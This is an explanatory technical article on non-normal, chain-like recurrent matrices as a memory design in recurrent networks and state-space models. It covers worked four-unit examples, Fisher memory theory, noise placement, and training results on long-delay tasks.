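# Non-normal, chain-like recurrent matrices as a memory design in recurrent networks and state-space models

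## Normal and non-normal recurrence, and three ways to hold a signal

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Any information the network keeps about earlier inputs must be stored in that vector. This memory can be organised as a chain, also called a delay line or shift register, in which each unit passes its value to the next, the newest input enters at the head, and the oldest is dropped from the end. The matrix that describes a chain is non-normal, which roughly means that its short-term behaviour can differ greatly from what its eigenvalues suggest. Machine-learning researchers have used chains and related structures as starting weights for recurrent networks and as small shift registers inside language models. The Legendre matrices in some newer sequence models are also related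 to chains.

The idea came from theoretical neuroscience. White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, asked how long a signal a linear network can store in its state at a single moment. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, looked for the fundamental limits of this storage. Goldman (2009), in *Memory without Feedback in a Neural Network*, showed that activity can outlast a stimulus by passing through a chain of network states, without the positive feedback that earlier researchers had thought necessary.

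### The recurrent update

The standard recurrent network follows the rule

h_t = f(W h_(t−1) + V x_t)

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state, V holds the input weights, and f is a nonlinear function, such as tanh, that acts on each unit separately. W is the recurrent matrix. Without f the network is linear, and its state is simply a sum over past inputs:

h_t = V x_t + W V x_(t−1) + W² V x_(t−2) + …

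An input from k steps ago therefore contributes W^k V x_(t−k) to the current state, so memory in a linear network depends on the powers of W. State-space models, which are sequence layers with a linear state update and usually nonlinear layers in between, use the same rule, and W is called the state matrix.

Training involves the same repeated multiplication by W. For a network to learn that an output depends on an input k steps back, the error signal has to travel backwards through k copies of W, each multiplied by the slope of f. When k is large, this product tends to shrink towards zero or blow up, which are known as the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Over a hundred steps, a single unit with a self-weight of 0.9 passes back about 0.00003 of the signal, while one with a self-weight of 1.1 multiplies it by nearly 14,000.

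A popular remedy is to make W orthogonal, so that multiplying by it never changes the length of a vector. Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, note that orthogonal networks are very good at memorising inputs over long spans but struggle when the task also requires ongoing computation on those inputs. Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, argue that when there is noise, the goal should be to make the signal stand out from it rather than to preserve length. Both groups turned to non-normal matrices instead.

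### Normality, the Schur form and the Henrici index

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is complex, the state also rotates, and the modulus gives the rescaling. A matrix W is normal if it commutes with its conjugate transpose, W W† = W† W. For a real matrix, W† is the ordinary transpose. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (Fruchart and Vitelli, 2026) gives the equivalent condition that matters most here, which is that a matrix is normal exactly when it has an orthonormal basis of eigenvectors. Symmetric, antisymmetric and orthogonal matrices are all normal.

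Under a normal matrix, the state splits into perpendicular components, and each component grows or shrinks independently at a rate set by its own eigenvalue. If every eigenvalue has modulus below one, the state gets shorter at every step.

Non-normal matrices lack this split. Their eigenvectors can point in similar directions, so a short state vector can be the difference of two long components that nearly cancel. When one component decays faster than the other, they no longer cancel, and the state can grow before it shrinks. Some non-normal matrices, including the open chain, do not have enough eigenvectors to span the space. Fruchart and Vitelli call these the most extreme case.

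The Schur form gives a cleaner view because it exists for every square matrix. It rewrites W as

W = P(Λ + T)P†

where the columns of P are orthonormal, Λ is diagonal and holds the eigenvalues, and T is strictly triangular, with nonzero entries on one side of the diagonal only. As Kerg and colleagues put it, T holds purely feedforward interactions between the orthogonal directions in P. Activity moves through T one way and cannot come back, so T on its own produces only transients. Two matrices with the same Λ and different T agree about the distant future and may disagree widely about the next few steps.

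The Henrici index measures the size of T. Its usual formula does not require the Schur form at all:

d(W) = √(‖W‖_F² − Σ|λ_i|²)

Here ‖W‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all entries, and the λ_i are the eigenvalues. Changing the orthonormal basis does not change the Frobenius norm, so the remainder after subtracting the squared magnitudes of the eigenvalues comes from T. The index is zero for normal matrices and positive for all others. To compare systems of different sizes, *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) divides it by ‖W‖_F, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

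Transient amplification is temporary growth of the state's norm in a system whose state finally decays. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, offer about the smallest possible example, a continuous-time system with two variables:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + αx₂, dx₂/dt = −2x₂

The eigenvalues are −1 and −2 for every α, so every disturbance eventually dies out. If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1, x₂ decays but feeds x₁, which follows α(e^(−t) − e^(−2t)) and peaks at α/4 when t = ln 2. With α = 10, the peak is 2.5, even though the starting state has length 1. In a normal system with the same eigenvalues, the length of the state would only decrease.

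### One pulse in four units

The three networks below each have four linear units and receive input at unit 1, but their wiring differs. In each matrix, the entry in row i and column j is the weight from unit j to unit i.

```
open chain     ring           self-exciting unit
0 0 0 0        0 0 0 1        1 0 0 0
1 0 0 0        1 0 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0        0 1 0 0        0 0 0 0
0 0 1 0        0 0 1 0        0 0 0 0
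```

The ring is the chain plus one weight from the last unit back to the first. In the third network, unit 1 excites itself with weight 1 and the other units have no connections. An input of 1 arrives at step 1 and nothing arrives afterwards.

| Step | Open chain | Ring | Self-exciting unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
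| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The pulse moves along the chain and is gone after four steps, because the fourth power of the matrix is zero. All four eigenvalues are therefore zero too. The all-zero matrix has the same eigenvalues but loses the pulse after one step, and a chain of four hundred units also has only zero eigenvalues, so the eigenvalues don't show how long any of these matrices holds a signal. The chain is non-normal because W W† and W† W differ, though only in their first and last entries. Both are diagonal, with entries 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 0 respectively. The chain's Henrici index is √3, about 1.73.

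The ring sends the pulse round forever. Its eigenvalues are 1, i, −1 and −i, all on the unit circle. The matrix is a permutation, so it is orthogonal and therefore normal, and its Henrici index is zero.

The self-exciting unit holds the pulse where it landed and adds any later input to it, so it is an integrator. Its matrix is symmetric and therefore normal, with eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0.

Suppose a longer input has the values 3, 0, 2 and 1 at steps 1 to 4. The chain and the ring both end up in the state (1, 2, 0, 3), which lists the whole sequence from newest to oldest, so a readout could recover each value and when it arrived. The integrator holds only the sum, 6, which would be the same if the values had come in any other order.

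Now add a fifth input of 4. The chain moves to (4, 1, 2, 0) and loses the initial 3. The ring moves to (7, 1, 2, 0) because the 3 returns to the first position and is added to the new 4, and no readout can separate the two. The ring therefore keeps order and timing only for sequences no longer than the ring. White and colleagues found the same problem in orthogonal networks generally, where inputs older than the number of units interfere with current ones. They let the state shrink a little at each step so that old inputs fade. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) states that the open shift register is equivalent to an orthogonal network that handles sequences of finite length and has a reset mechanism.

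Adding up the four units of the chain gives the sum of the last four inputs, and adding up the units of the ring gives the sum of all inputs so far. Either can therefore act as an integrator over some span, but an integrator cannot act as a chain or a ring. Goldman's feedforward networks use this property. They can be tuned to integrate their inputs perfectly even though the activity inside them keeps moving, so a steady output is weak evidence for a steady internal state.

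Much of this still holds when f is nonlinear. Orhan and Pitkow compare a chain with a network whose recurrent matrix is the identity, so that each unit excites only itself. In the chain, an input that has moved along three units has passed through f three times, which distorts it but doesn't mix it with other inputs. In the identity network with equal input weights, every unit holds the same nested expression f(f(…f(s₁) + s₂…) + s_N), which distorts each input and mixes it with the others.

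Chains in practice are also harder to spot than those in the matrices above. White and colleagues note that a plain delay line is extremely sensitive to the loss of a single neuron, and they describe a distributed version whose links run between orthonormal patterns of activity spread over the whole network. Its weight matrix can be full, with no visible diagonal of ones, but it has the same eigenvalues and Henrici index as the plain chain.

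### Chains that do not amplify, sequences that are normal

Non-normality makes transient amplification possible but does not guarantee it. The four-unit chain with weights of one has a normalised Henrici index of 1, the maximum, but it never increases the length of a state, because each step only moves three of the values along and discards the fourth. With weights of 1.5, the pulse has size 1, 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 before it vanishes, which is transient amplification even though all eigenvalues are still zero. With weights of 0.5, the pulse shrinks as it travels. The normalised index is 1 in all three cases, so a high value does not prove that a matrix amplifies.

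Fish and Bollt (2022), in *Non-normality, optimality and synchronization*, illustrate that a non-normal matrix need not produce growth. Their continuous-time example has rows (−1, α) and (0, −1), and is non-normal for any nonzero α. The norm can grow only if the symmetric part of the matrix has a positive eigenvalue. The larger of its eigenvalues is α/2 − 1, so growth requires α above 2. In discrete time, the corresponding test is whether the largest singular value of W, the most it can stretch any vector in one step, exceeds one. The theory of Fisher memory, a measure of the information a noisy state carries about a past input, addresses how much amplification helps a memory when the network is noisy.

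The other mistake is to assume that a network is non-normal because activity moves from unit to unit. Activity also moves this way in the ring, which is normal. *Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks* (2019) similarly cautions that long directed paths do not necessarily imply strong non-normality. The chain and the ring often appear together in work on echo state networks, where the recurrent weights stay fixed and only the readout is trained. *Minimal Deterministic Echo State Networks Outperform Random Reservoirs in Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) lists a "delay line", with weight r on every link, and a "simple cycle", which adds a link of weight r from the last unit to the first. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) describes the cycle's update as essentially a discrete shift on the ring.

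Closing the four-unit chain with a weight of ε moves its eigenvalues from zero to the fourth roots of ε. A weight of 0.01 gives them a modulus of about 0.32. In a chain of a hundred units, a closing weight of one ten-billionth gives a modulus of about 0.79, although a pulse going down the chain would barely change. Eigenvalues of strongly non-normal matrices are sensitive to small changes in the weights, so those computed from trained weights need to be interpreted cautiously.

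### Slow modes, line attractors and trained networks

The self-exciting unit is the simplest case of a slow mode, a direction of the state that decays slowly because its discrete-time eigenvalue is close to one. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, a stored value halves in about 69 steps, and with 0.999, in about 693. Long memory of this kind requires precise weights. In a biological example from lecture slides hosted by the mathematics institute SLMath, a single neuron loses its activity in about 100 milliseconds, so holding a memory for about 30 seconds requires a feedback weight within roughly 0.3% of one.

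A line attractor is a line of stable or nearly stable states along which a network can hold a continuous value. In the four-unit example, the line consists of the states (c, 0, 0, 0), which remain fixed for any c. A disturbance to units 2, 3 or 4 disappears at the next step, but a disturbance to unit 1 remains because nothing pulls the state back along the line. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, used a line attractor, produced by precisely tuned positive feedback, to explain how the brain remembers eye position.

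The ring also has a nonlinear relative, the limit cycle, which is a closed loop that the state follows repeatedly and that attracts nearby states.

The ring also has an eigenvalue of exactly one, which preserves the sum of its units, so an eigenvalue near one is not enough to identify an integrator. A sequence of active units is not enough to identify a chain, either. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained small networks to withhold a response for a set delay and found that slow states and limit cycles could produce equivalent sequences during the trial. The two differed only after the trial, when the limit cycles repeated the sequence and the slow-state networks settled down.

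A designer can set the recurrent matrix to be a chain, a ring or an integrator, but gradient descent can then change it. Recent theory suggests that the kind of memory a network uses after training depends on what the training rewards. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study a linear network that must reproduce a stimulus after a delay. They find that a preference for small weights leads to a single persistent mode, while a preference for low activity leads to an amplifying chain with some feedback. Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, optimised a two-neuron network for recall in the presence of noise. The network first developed an approximate line attractor, then feedforward dynamics, and finally rotation.

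## Theory: how much a noisy linear chain can remember

Without noise, the size of a stored value hardly matters. The four-unit chain with weights of 0.5 shrinks a pulse to an eighth of its size by the last unit, and a readout can multiply by eight and recover the input exactly. In a noisy network, multiplying by eight enlarges the noise as well, so what counts is how far the signal stands above the noise. Ganguli and colleagues analysed this for a linear network that receives noise at every unit and every step:

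h_t = W h_(t−1) + v s_t + z_t

The scalar s_t is the input, and v is the vector of input weights, with norm 1. The noise z_t is Gaussian with variance ε and is independent across units and time steps. The formulas below use ε = 1. All eigenvalues of W have modulus below 1, so the accumulated noise stays finite.

### The Fisher memory curve

Noise from k steps ago has passed through the same k multiplications by W as an input of that age, so the noise in the state has the covariance

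C = Σ W^k (W^k)'

where the prime marks the transpose and k runs from zero upwards. The Fisher memory curve sets the signal against this noise:

J(k) = v' (W^k)' C^(−1) W^k v

Fisher information measures how much the distribution of the state shifts when the input changes slightly. In this Gaussian setting, it equals the squared signal divided by the noise variance for the best linear readout. J(k) is the Fisher information about the input from k steps ago. The readout recovers that input with an error variance of 1/J(k), so J(k) = 0.25 means an error variance of 4. The sum of J(k) over all k is the total Fisher memory, J_tot.

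Ganguli and colleagues proved that the total is exactly 1 for every stable normal matrix and at most N for any network of N units.

The result for normal matrices follows from the perpendicular components described earlier. In a component with eigenvalue λ, the squared signal shrinks by |λ|² per step, while the noise variance settles at 1/(1 − |λ|²). If v_i is the part of v that lies along component i, then

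J(k) = Σ |v_i|² |λ_i|^(2k) (1 − |λ_i|²)

Summing over k cancels the eigenvalues and leaves Σ |v_i|², which is 1 because v has length 1.

A slow mode therefore has no more total memory than a fast one. A unit with a self-weight of 0.5 has J(0) = 0.75, but almost all the information is gone four steps later. With a self-weight of 0.99, the information takes about 34 steps to halve, but J(0) is only 0.02 because old noise lasts as long as old signal. Ganguli writes in *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory* that normal networks can only redistribute the input's signal-to-noise ratio across time.

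### The curve of a chain

In a chain whose links all have weight √a and whose input enters at the first unit, the first unit holds only its own noise. The second holds its own noise plus the first unit's earlier noise, whose variance the link has multiplied by a. Continuing down the chain, unit i has noise variance 1 + a + … + a^(i−1). No noise value is in two units at once, so the noise in different units is uncorrelated and C is diagonal.

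The input from k steps ago sits in unit k + 1 with a squared size of a^k. Dividing by the noise variance there gives

J(k) = a^k (a − 1)/(a^(k+1) − 1)

or 1/(k + 1) when a = 1. From k = N onwards, J(k) is zero because the input has left the chain. For 100 units, the formula gives these values:

| Link weight | J_tot | J(99), the oldest input | Size of the signal at the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
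| 0.95 | 3.03 | 0.000004 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 5.19 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 12.1 | 0.093 | 125 |
| 2 | 75.3 | 0.75 | 6 × 10^29 |

Kerg and colleagues report the same totals for the weights 0.95, 1 and 1.05. In their table α is the weight, but in their formula it is the squared weight. Every chain in the table, including the one that shrinks its signal, has a total above 1, the total for a normal matrix.

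Adding units helps only some of these chains. According to Ganguli, as the number of units N increases, total memory stays bounded for weights below one, grows like log N at one, and grows in proportion to N above one. Going from 100 to 1,000 units leaves the total at 3.03 for a weight of 0.95, raises it from 5.19 to 7.49 for a weight of 1, and raises it from 12 to about 96 for a weight of 1.05. At 1.05, however, the signal grows by a factor of roughly 10^21 along the 1,000-unit chain, which no physical or numerical system could sustain for long.

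The links need not be equal. If p_j is the squared size of the signal after j links, the same calculation gives

J(k) = 1/(1/p_0 + 1/p_1 + … + 1/p_k)

J(k) levels off above zero as the chain gets longer only if the sum in the denominator stays bounded, which requires the signal's power to grow faster than linearly. This is why, in Ganguli and colleagues, a network near the upper bound must amplify its input superlinearly for a time of order N.

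A chain remembers more when the signal grows early. Suppose the first link has weight 125 and all the others have weight 1. The signal ends up as large as in the chain with weights of 1.05, but the total is 99.7 instead of 12.1, because the signal is fully amplified before most of the noise enters. Such a first link has the same effect as a stronger input connection, which the fixed length of v otherwise rules out.

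Variants of the chain can also have a high total. Orhan and Pitkow describe a version with weak backward links, whose total still grows in proportion to N and whose signal fades gradually at the end instead of vanishing. Kerg and colleagues gave every unit a self-weight of 0.2, which raised the total for link weights of 1 from 5.19 to 16.2 and let some memory last beyond 100 steps. But this chain also amplifies the signal. Each unit passes on its whole value and keeps a fifth of it, so a pulse grows more than ten-million-fold over 99 steps. Kerg and colleagues also derived a lower bound for triangular matrices in general.

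### The fixed budget over input directions

If the input instead enters the last unit of the chain with weights of 1.05, the signal is present for a single step and then drops off the end. The last unit is also the noisiest, with a noise variance of about 169,000, because it collects amplified noise from the 99 units before it. The total memory is therefore 1/169,000, or about 0.000006. This is two million times smaller than before, although the recurrent matrix, its eigenvalues and its Henrici index are unchanged.

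The explanation is a budget that holds for every stable matrix. Collect everything in J_tot except the input weights into one matrix:

M = Σ (W^k)' C^(−1) W^k, so that J_tot = v' M v

Moving the first factor of a matrix product to the end does not change the product's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of M therefore equals the trace of C^(−1) Σ W^k (W^k)', which is C^(−1) C, the identity matrix. Its trace is N, so the average of J_tot over all input directions is 1. The upper bound follows because M has no negative eigenvalues and they add up to N, so none can exceed N. A network that reached N for one input direction would have no memory for inputs in any perpendicular direction.

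In the four-unit chain with weights of 1, the noise variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An input at unit 1 has a total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08. Inputs at units 2, 3 and 4 have totals of 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, and the four totals add up to 4. In the 100-unit chain with weights of 1.05, only the first 21 units are better entry points than any unit of a normal network.

Non-normality thus redistributes memory among input directions without adding any on average, so a chain's memory depends on its input weights as well as its recurrent matrix. With random input weights, a chain has an expected total memory of 1, the same as an orthogonal network. Chain initializations therefore feed the input into the head of the chain.

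Ganguli and colleagues stated the budget in 2008 for stable networks observed over an infinite past. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) extends it to a finite number of steps n. When the sums for C and M stop after n terms, the trace of M is still N, and if the recurrent matrix is normal, M is exactly the identity for every n. The finite version also covers orthogonal matrices, whose eigenvalues all lie on the unit circle and for which the infinite sum C diverges.

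Two steps are already enough to tell normal from non-normal. Lee shows that

M_2 = I + (I + W W')^(−1) − (I + W' W)^(−1)

which is the identity exactly when W is normal. For the four-unit chain, M_2 has the diagonal entries 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. Every non-normal matrix has at least one input direction above 1 and one below.

Lee measured how far above 1 the total rises for matrices whose powers neither grow without limit nor decay to zero. Each matrix was S Q S^(−1), where Q is a random 32-by-32 orthogonal matrix and S is a change of coordinates. The condition number of S, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, measures how skewed the new coordinates are. The table gives Lee's medians over eight draws, with totals taken over 2,048 steps and growth over 4,096.

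| Condition number of S | Largest growth of any state | Best direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (orthogonal) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 7.88 | 4.31 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 68.9 | 7.72 | 0.0008 |

The gains are well short of the ceiling of 32 and increase only with the logarithm of the growth. Open chains fall outside this family because a chain discards the contents of its last unit at each step, so its matrix has no inverse. A chain concentrates its total memory on the latest N inputs, whereas Lee's matrices spread theirs almost evenly over the whole past, so each input's share shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

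The best input direction for the network may not be the best for a system that reads from it. Lee connected these networks to a separate 16-unit store and looked for the input direction that put the most information into the store. That direction delivered a median of 22% more information than the network's own best direction. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* reports a related result for randomly connected linear integrators. As these networks grow, the input direction they amplify most becomes nearly perpendicular to their most persistent mode. The best starting state for strong activity at the end of a delay still overlapped heavily with the most amplified direction, so non-normal dynamics can help load even a memory that ends in a slow mode.

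### Where the noise enters

The budget depends on noise that enters inside the loop and travels along the same links as the signal. Moving the noise changes the totals completely. For the 100-unit chain with input at the first unit and noise of variance 1, they are:

| Place of the noise | Total, weights of 1 | Total, weights of 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit, every step | 5.19 | 12.1 |
| The input only | 100 | 100 |
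| The readout of each unit only | 100 | 169,000 |

The network amplifies noise that arrives with the input along with the signal, so amplification cannot separate them. Readout noise does not pass through the network, so amplification raises the signal relative to the noise. *Efficient Communication over Complex Dynamical Networks* places the noise at the receiver, and Lee points out that its directed chains gain capacity through non-normal amplification. That capacity can rise while the Fisher budget for noise inside the loop stays fixed, so results from one setting do not carry over to the other.

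How much a network can remember also depends on the amount of noise. J_tot is relative to the signal-to-noise ratio at the input, which is 1/ε for a signal of power 1, so the absolute information is J_tot/ε. A normal network, whose J_tot is 1, can therefore remember more than one input when the noise is low. With ε = 0.0001, its absolute total is 10,000, or 25 per input when spread evenly over 400 inputs.

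White and colleagues had considered this low-noise case earlier, using the same noise inside the loop but a different measure. They scored how closely a linear readout could reproduce each past input, from 0 for no reconstruction to 1 for perfect reconstruction, and defined capacity as the delay at which the score drops below one half. For random orthogonal networks, capacity grew in proportion to N when the noise variance shrank as 1/N. A chain does better, and with 400 units, weights close to 1 and ε = 0.0001, their formula gives a score of 0.96 for the oldest input without amplification. When noise is this low, the case for a chain over an orthogonal matrix is much weaker than the comparison of 12 with 1 suggests.

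White and colleagues also simulated matrices with independent Gaussian entries. These matrices are non-normal, but their capacity did not grow in proportion to N. Ganguli similarly calls the liquid state machine, a model with fixed random wiring, "too normal" for good memory. These results suggest that a random recurrent matrix is unlikely to contain a useful chain by chance.

### Saturation, timing and interference

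Real units cannot represent a value 125 times larger than the input and still resolve the input. Ganguli and colleagues find that when units saturate, the limit on total memory falls from N to √N, or from 100 to 10 in a network of 100 units. The best design is then a chain of layers that get steadily wider. Layer k has about k units, and the links leaving it have strengths of about 1/k, so the signal as a whole grows while each unit's share stays within range. A chain with L layers needs about L²/2 units, and its total memory is roughly L. Their example has 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons. With a time constant of 10 milliseconds per neuron, it holds a 1.35-second sequence.

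The √N limit applies to units that operate in the linear part of their range, so it does not cover a network that uses its nonlinearity to clean up the signal at each stage. Orhan and Pitkow also tested nonlinear networks of 100 units without noise, recovering old inputs from the current state with a linear decoder. The chain again did better than a random orthogonal network, but this was a small demonstration with fixed weights and without a theoretical bound.

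J(k) also assumes that we know how long ago the input arrived, so that the readout can use only unit k + 1 of the chain. A readout that adds up all 100 units with weights of 1 responds to an input of any age, but its noise variance is 5,050. The information falls to 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for even the oldest input when the timing is known. Lee found a similar problem in the 16-unit store, which kept transforming its contents after the input ended. A decoder trained for one delay was 77% accurate at that delay and 50% accurate, no better than chance, at others, although the stored information was exactly the same. Adjusting the decoder for the known transformation restored the accuracy.

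The curve J(k) also assumes that all the other inputs are known when it measures the information about one input, which favours the alternatives to the chain. The assumption makes no difference for a chain with input at the head, because each input sits in its own unit and the noise in different units is uncorrelated. A single self-exciting unit, however, holds only a weighted sum of its inputs. Its total of 1 counts the information about each input as though the others could be subtracted, which is impossible for a readout that has only the unit's single value.

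### Chains against attractors

A line attractor has to hold a value while noise pushes its state along the line. *Noise Tolerance of Attractor and Feedforward Memory Models* (Lim and Goldman, 2012) used Fisher information to compare line attractors with feedforward networks at remembering the size of one brief stimulus. Among purely linear networks, the feedforward ones did better. Noise leaves a feedforward chain at the far end along with the signal, so the chain can amplify the signal without noise overwhelming it, whereas an attractor has to let the stored value decay to limit the noise.

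Lim and Goldman found that attractors can instead outperform chains if neurons have a limited range, or if the arrival of the stimulus resets the noise. If a single self-exciting unit with weight 1 starts from zero, with no accumulated noise, when the input arrives, it has collected k + 1 noise values after k further steps. Its information is then 1/(k + 1), the same as that of the chain with weights of 1. If the unit has already been running for 1,000 steps, the information is only 1/(k + 1,001). The chain needs no reset because old noise passes out of its end, but it uses N units to do what the reset integrator does with one. A limited range hurts the chain because only one stage holds the value at a time, while an attractor can spread a single value over all its neurons for the whole delay.

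These comparisons are for storing one value. They do not cover sequences, which an integrator cannot hold even without noise. Chains and attractors are also not the only designs for storing one value; the rotating network of Ritter and Chadwick is another.

### Learning lies outside the theory

These results describe a given recurrent matrix and given input weights, and don't show that gradient descent would find a chain or keep one it started with. J_tot also counts every past input equally, whereas a task may depend on only a few inputs, and the network may do better by forgetting the rest. Amplification, which helps memory here, could make training harder. In the linear chain with weights of 1.05, an error signal travelling back from the last unit to the first grows by the same factor of 125 as the signal going forward.

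Lee's training experiments address a narrower question. A fixed 32-unit network fed the 16-unit store for 24 steps, and the task was to tell whether one designated input had been positive or negative. Training adjusted only the input weights and a linear readout, and did not use the Fisher matrix. Over 160 runs, the learned input weights reached a median of more than 99.8% of the maximum possible information for the task. Random directions reached 14% for non-normal networks and 26% for normal ones. In another 320 runs, Lee trained input weights separately for an input at the first step and for one halfway through. The two sets of weights differed as the theory predicted in all 16 draws, for both normal and non-normal networks.

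Gradient descent can thus find the good input direction for a linear network whose recurrent weights are fixed. Because those weights were not trained, these runs provide no evidence that training produces non-normal structure. Lee states that it remains untested whether trained nonlinear models discover such input directions.

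## Training experiments that start from a chain

Lee's experiments left the recurrent weights fixed. Orhan and Pitkow trained them, to see whether a network learns long tasks better when its recurrent matrix starts out as a chain. They compared four initializations, that is, settings of the weights before training:

- the identity matrix
- a random orthogonal matrix
- a chain
- a chain with feedback, whose forward links have weight 0.99 and whose backward links have a smaller weight β

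The identity and orthogonal matrices are normal, and the two chains are not. For the chains, Orhan and Pitkow also set the input weights so that the input enters at the head. The chain had already done better in their decoding test of untrained networks. Training is a different test, because gradient descent can change the chain from the first update.

### Three long tasks

In the copy-500 task, the network reads ten random symbols, waits 500 steps and then has to reproduce them in order. In addition-750, the network reads a random number and a marker, either 0 or 1, at each of 750 steps. Only two of the markers are 1, and at the end the network has to output the sum of the two marked numbers. In permuted sequential MNIST, the network reads the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit one at a time, in a scrambled order that is the same for every image, and then has to identify the digit.

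Orhan and Pitkow report that non-normal networks outperformed orthogonal ones across their benchmarks. The run counts for copy-500 show how large the difference was and how often training failed anyway:

| Initialization | Runs | Runs that reached the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 462 | 46 |
| Chain with feedback | 462 | 11 |
| Identity | 594 | 0 |
| Random orthogonal | 594 | 0 |

At the chain's success rate, 594 runs would have produced about 59 successes, so the two zeros are unlikely to be due to chance. But nine out of ten chain runs also failed, and adding feedback made failure more common. Because the runs covered several values of β and other settings, the rates show how often a search over settings succeeded, not how reliably a well-tuned network trains.

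Starting from a chain mostly helps plain recurrent networks. In Orhan and Pitkow's language-modeling experiments, an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it stores and forgets) did much better than the plain networks. Initializing the LSTM's recurrent weights as a chain did not help, except in a mixed initialization scheme. One likely reason is that an LSTM's gates can already keep a stored value almost unchanged over many steps.

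### The N-step limit

The input sequences in all three tasks are much longer than the chains. The networks had 100 units for copy-500 and addition-750, and 25 for the 784-pixel task. As in the four-unit example, a chain of N units holds only the last N inputs, and no choice of nonlinearity f can extend this limit.

The same limit applies to the error signal in training. The matrix of a chain is strictly triangular, and it stays strictly triangular when multiplied by the slopes of the nonlinearity f. The product of N such N-by-N matrices is always zero. For a pure chain, the gradient across N or more steps is therefore exactly zero at the start of training, for any choice of f.

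On copy-500, all ten symbols drop off the end of a 100-unit chain about 400 steps before the network has to reproduce them. In the usual addition task, one marked number falls in each half of the sequence. By the end, the first is at least 375 steps old, and the second is among the last 100 inputs in only 27% of sequences. With 25 units, the final state of the image network reflects 25 pixels, or 3% of the image.

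Feedback hardly changes this. A chain with forward weight 0.99 and backward weight β has the eigenvalues

2√(0.99β) cos(jπ/(N + 1)), for j = 1, …, N

so none exceeds 2√(0.99β). For β = 0.07, the largest value tried, this is about 0.53. The matrix is strongly non-normal, so its eigenvalues alone do not rule out a large response after 500 steps. But a change of coordinates turns it into a symmetric matrix, and the condition number of that change limits how far the powers can exceed what the eigenvalues suggest. For 100 units, the condition number is about 10^57, while 0.53^500 is about 10^−139. The 500th power can therefore stretch a state by at most about 10^−82. The smallest positive number in the single-precision arithmetic common in machine learning is about 10^−45, so here too the gradient across 500 steps is zero in practice.

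The successful networks recalled symbols after 500 steps with 100 units, so each must have acquired at least one loop and stopped being a chain. If a recurrent matrix has no loops, counting self-connections as loops, its units can be renumbered to make it strictly triangular, and the limit of N inputs applies again. The 46 successes are evidence that a chain is a good place to start training, but they provide little evidence about how well a chain remembers.

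### How training could get past the limit

Orhan and Pitkow leave this open, and the answer is not obvious. In a chain of N units, the gradient for a missing weight can reach somewhat further back than N steps. One example is the weight from the last unit to the first. The last unit holds an input that is already N − 1 steps old, and a signal fed back to the first unit can influence the output up to N − 1 steps later. The first update can therefore respond to dependencies across as many as 2N − 1 steps, which is 199 for 100 units and 49 for 25, but it contains no information about what to recall after 500 steps.

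The first update will nevertheless change many weights for other reasons, such as learning to output blanks during the delay. Once there are small weights outside the chain, the gradient for the actual task is no longer exactly zero. In a network of 100 units, a signal that has to last 500 steps must cross at least five of the new links, because it can follow the original chain for at most 99 steps in a row. If each new weight is 0.001 and the chain weights are 1, a single such path transmits at most 10^−15 of the signal. Many paths add up, and chain weights above 1 would offset part of the loss, but the gradient would still start out extremely small.

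Addition and image classification are easier because a network can first learn to use the second marked number in sequences where it arrives late, or the last few pixels of an image. The loops formed this way may then let it use earlier inputs. Copy-500 has no such easy cases, because the network has to remember every symbol for the full delay. The puzzle is therefore greatest for the task where the chain has its clearest advantage. Saving the recurrent matrices of the 46 successful runs at intervals during training would show which loops appeared and when. The puzzle arises only if the recurrent matrix started as an exact chain, since small random entries elsewhere would have provided loops from the beginning.

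For linear networks, theory limits what any loops could achieve. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025), in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how well a network with S units can output the input from K steps ago when K is larger than S. If the inputs are white noise, meaning they are unrelated from step to step, the mean squared error is at least 1 − S/K, compared with 1 for always outputting zero. With 100 units and a lag of 500, the error is at least 0.8. A network can come close to this bound by averaging the inputs over a window of about K/S steps around the target step, or about five steps in this example.

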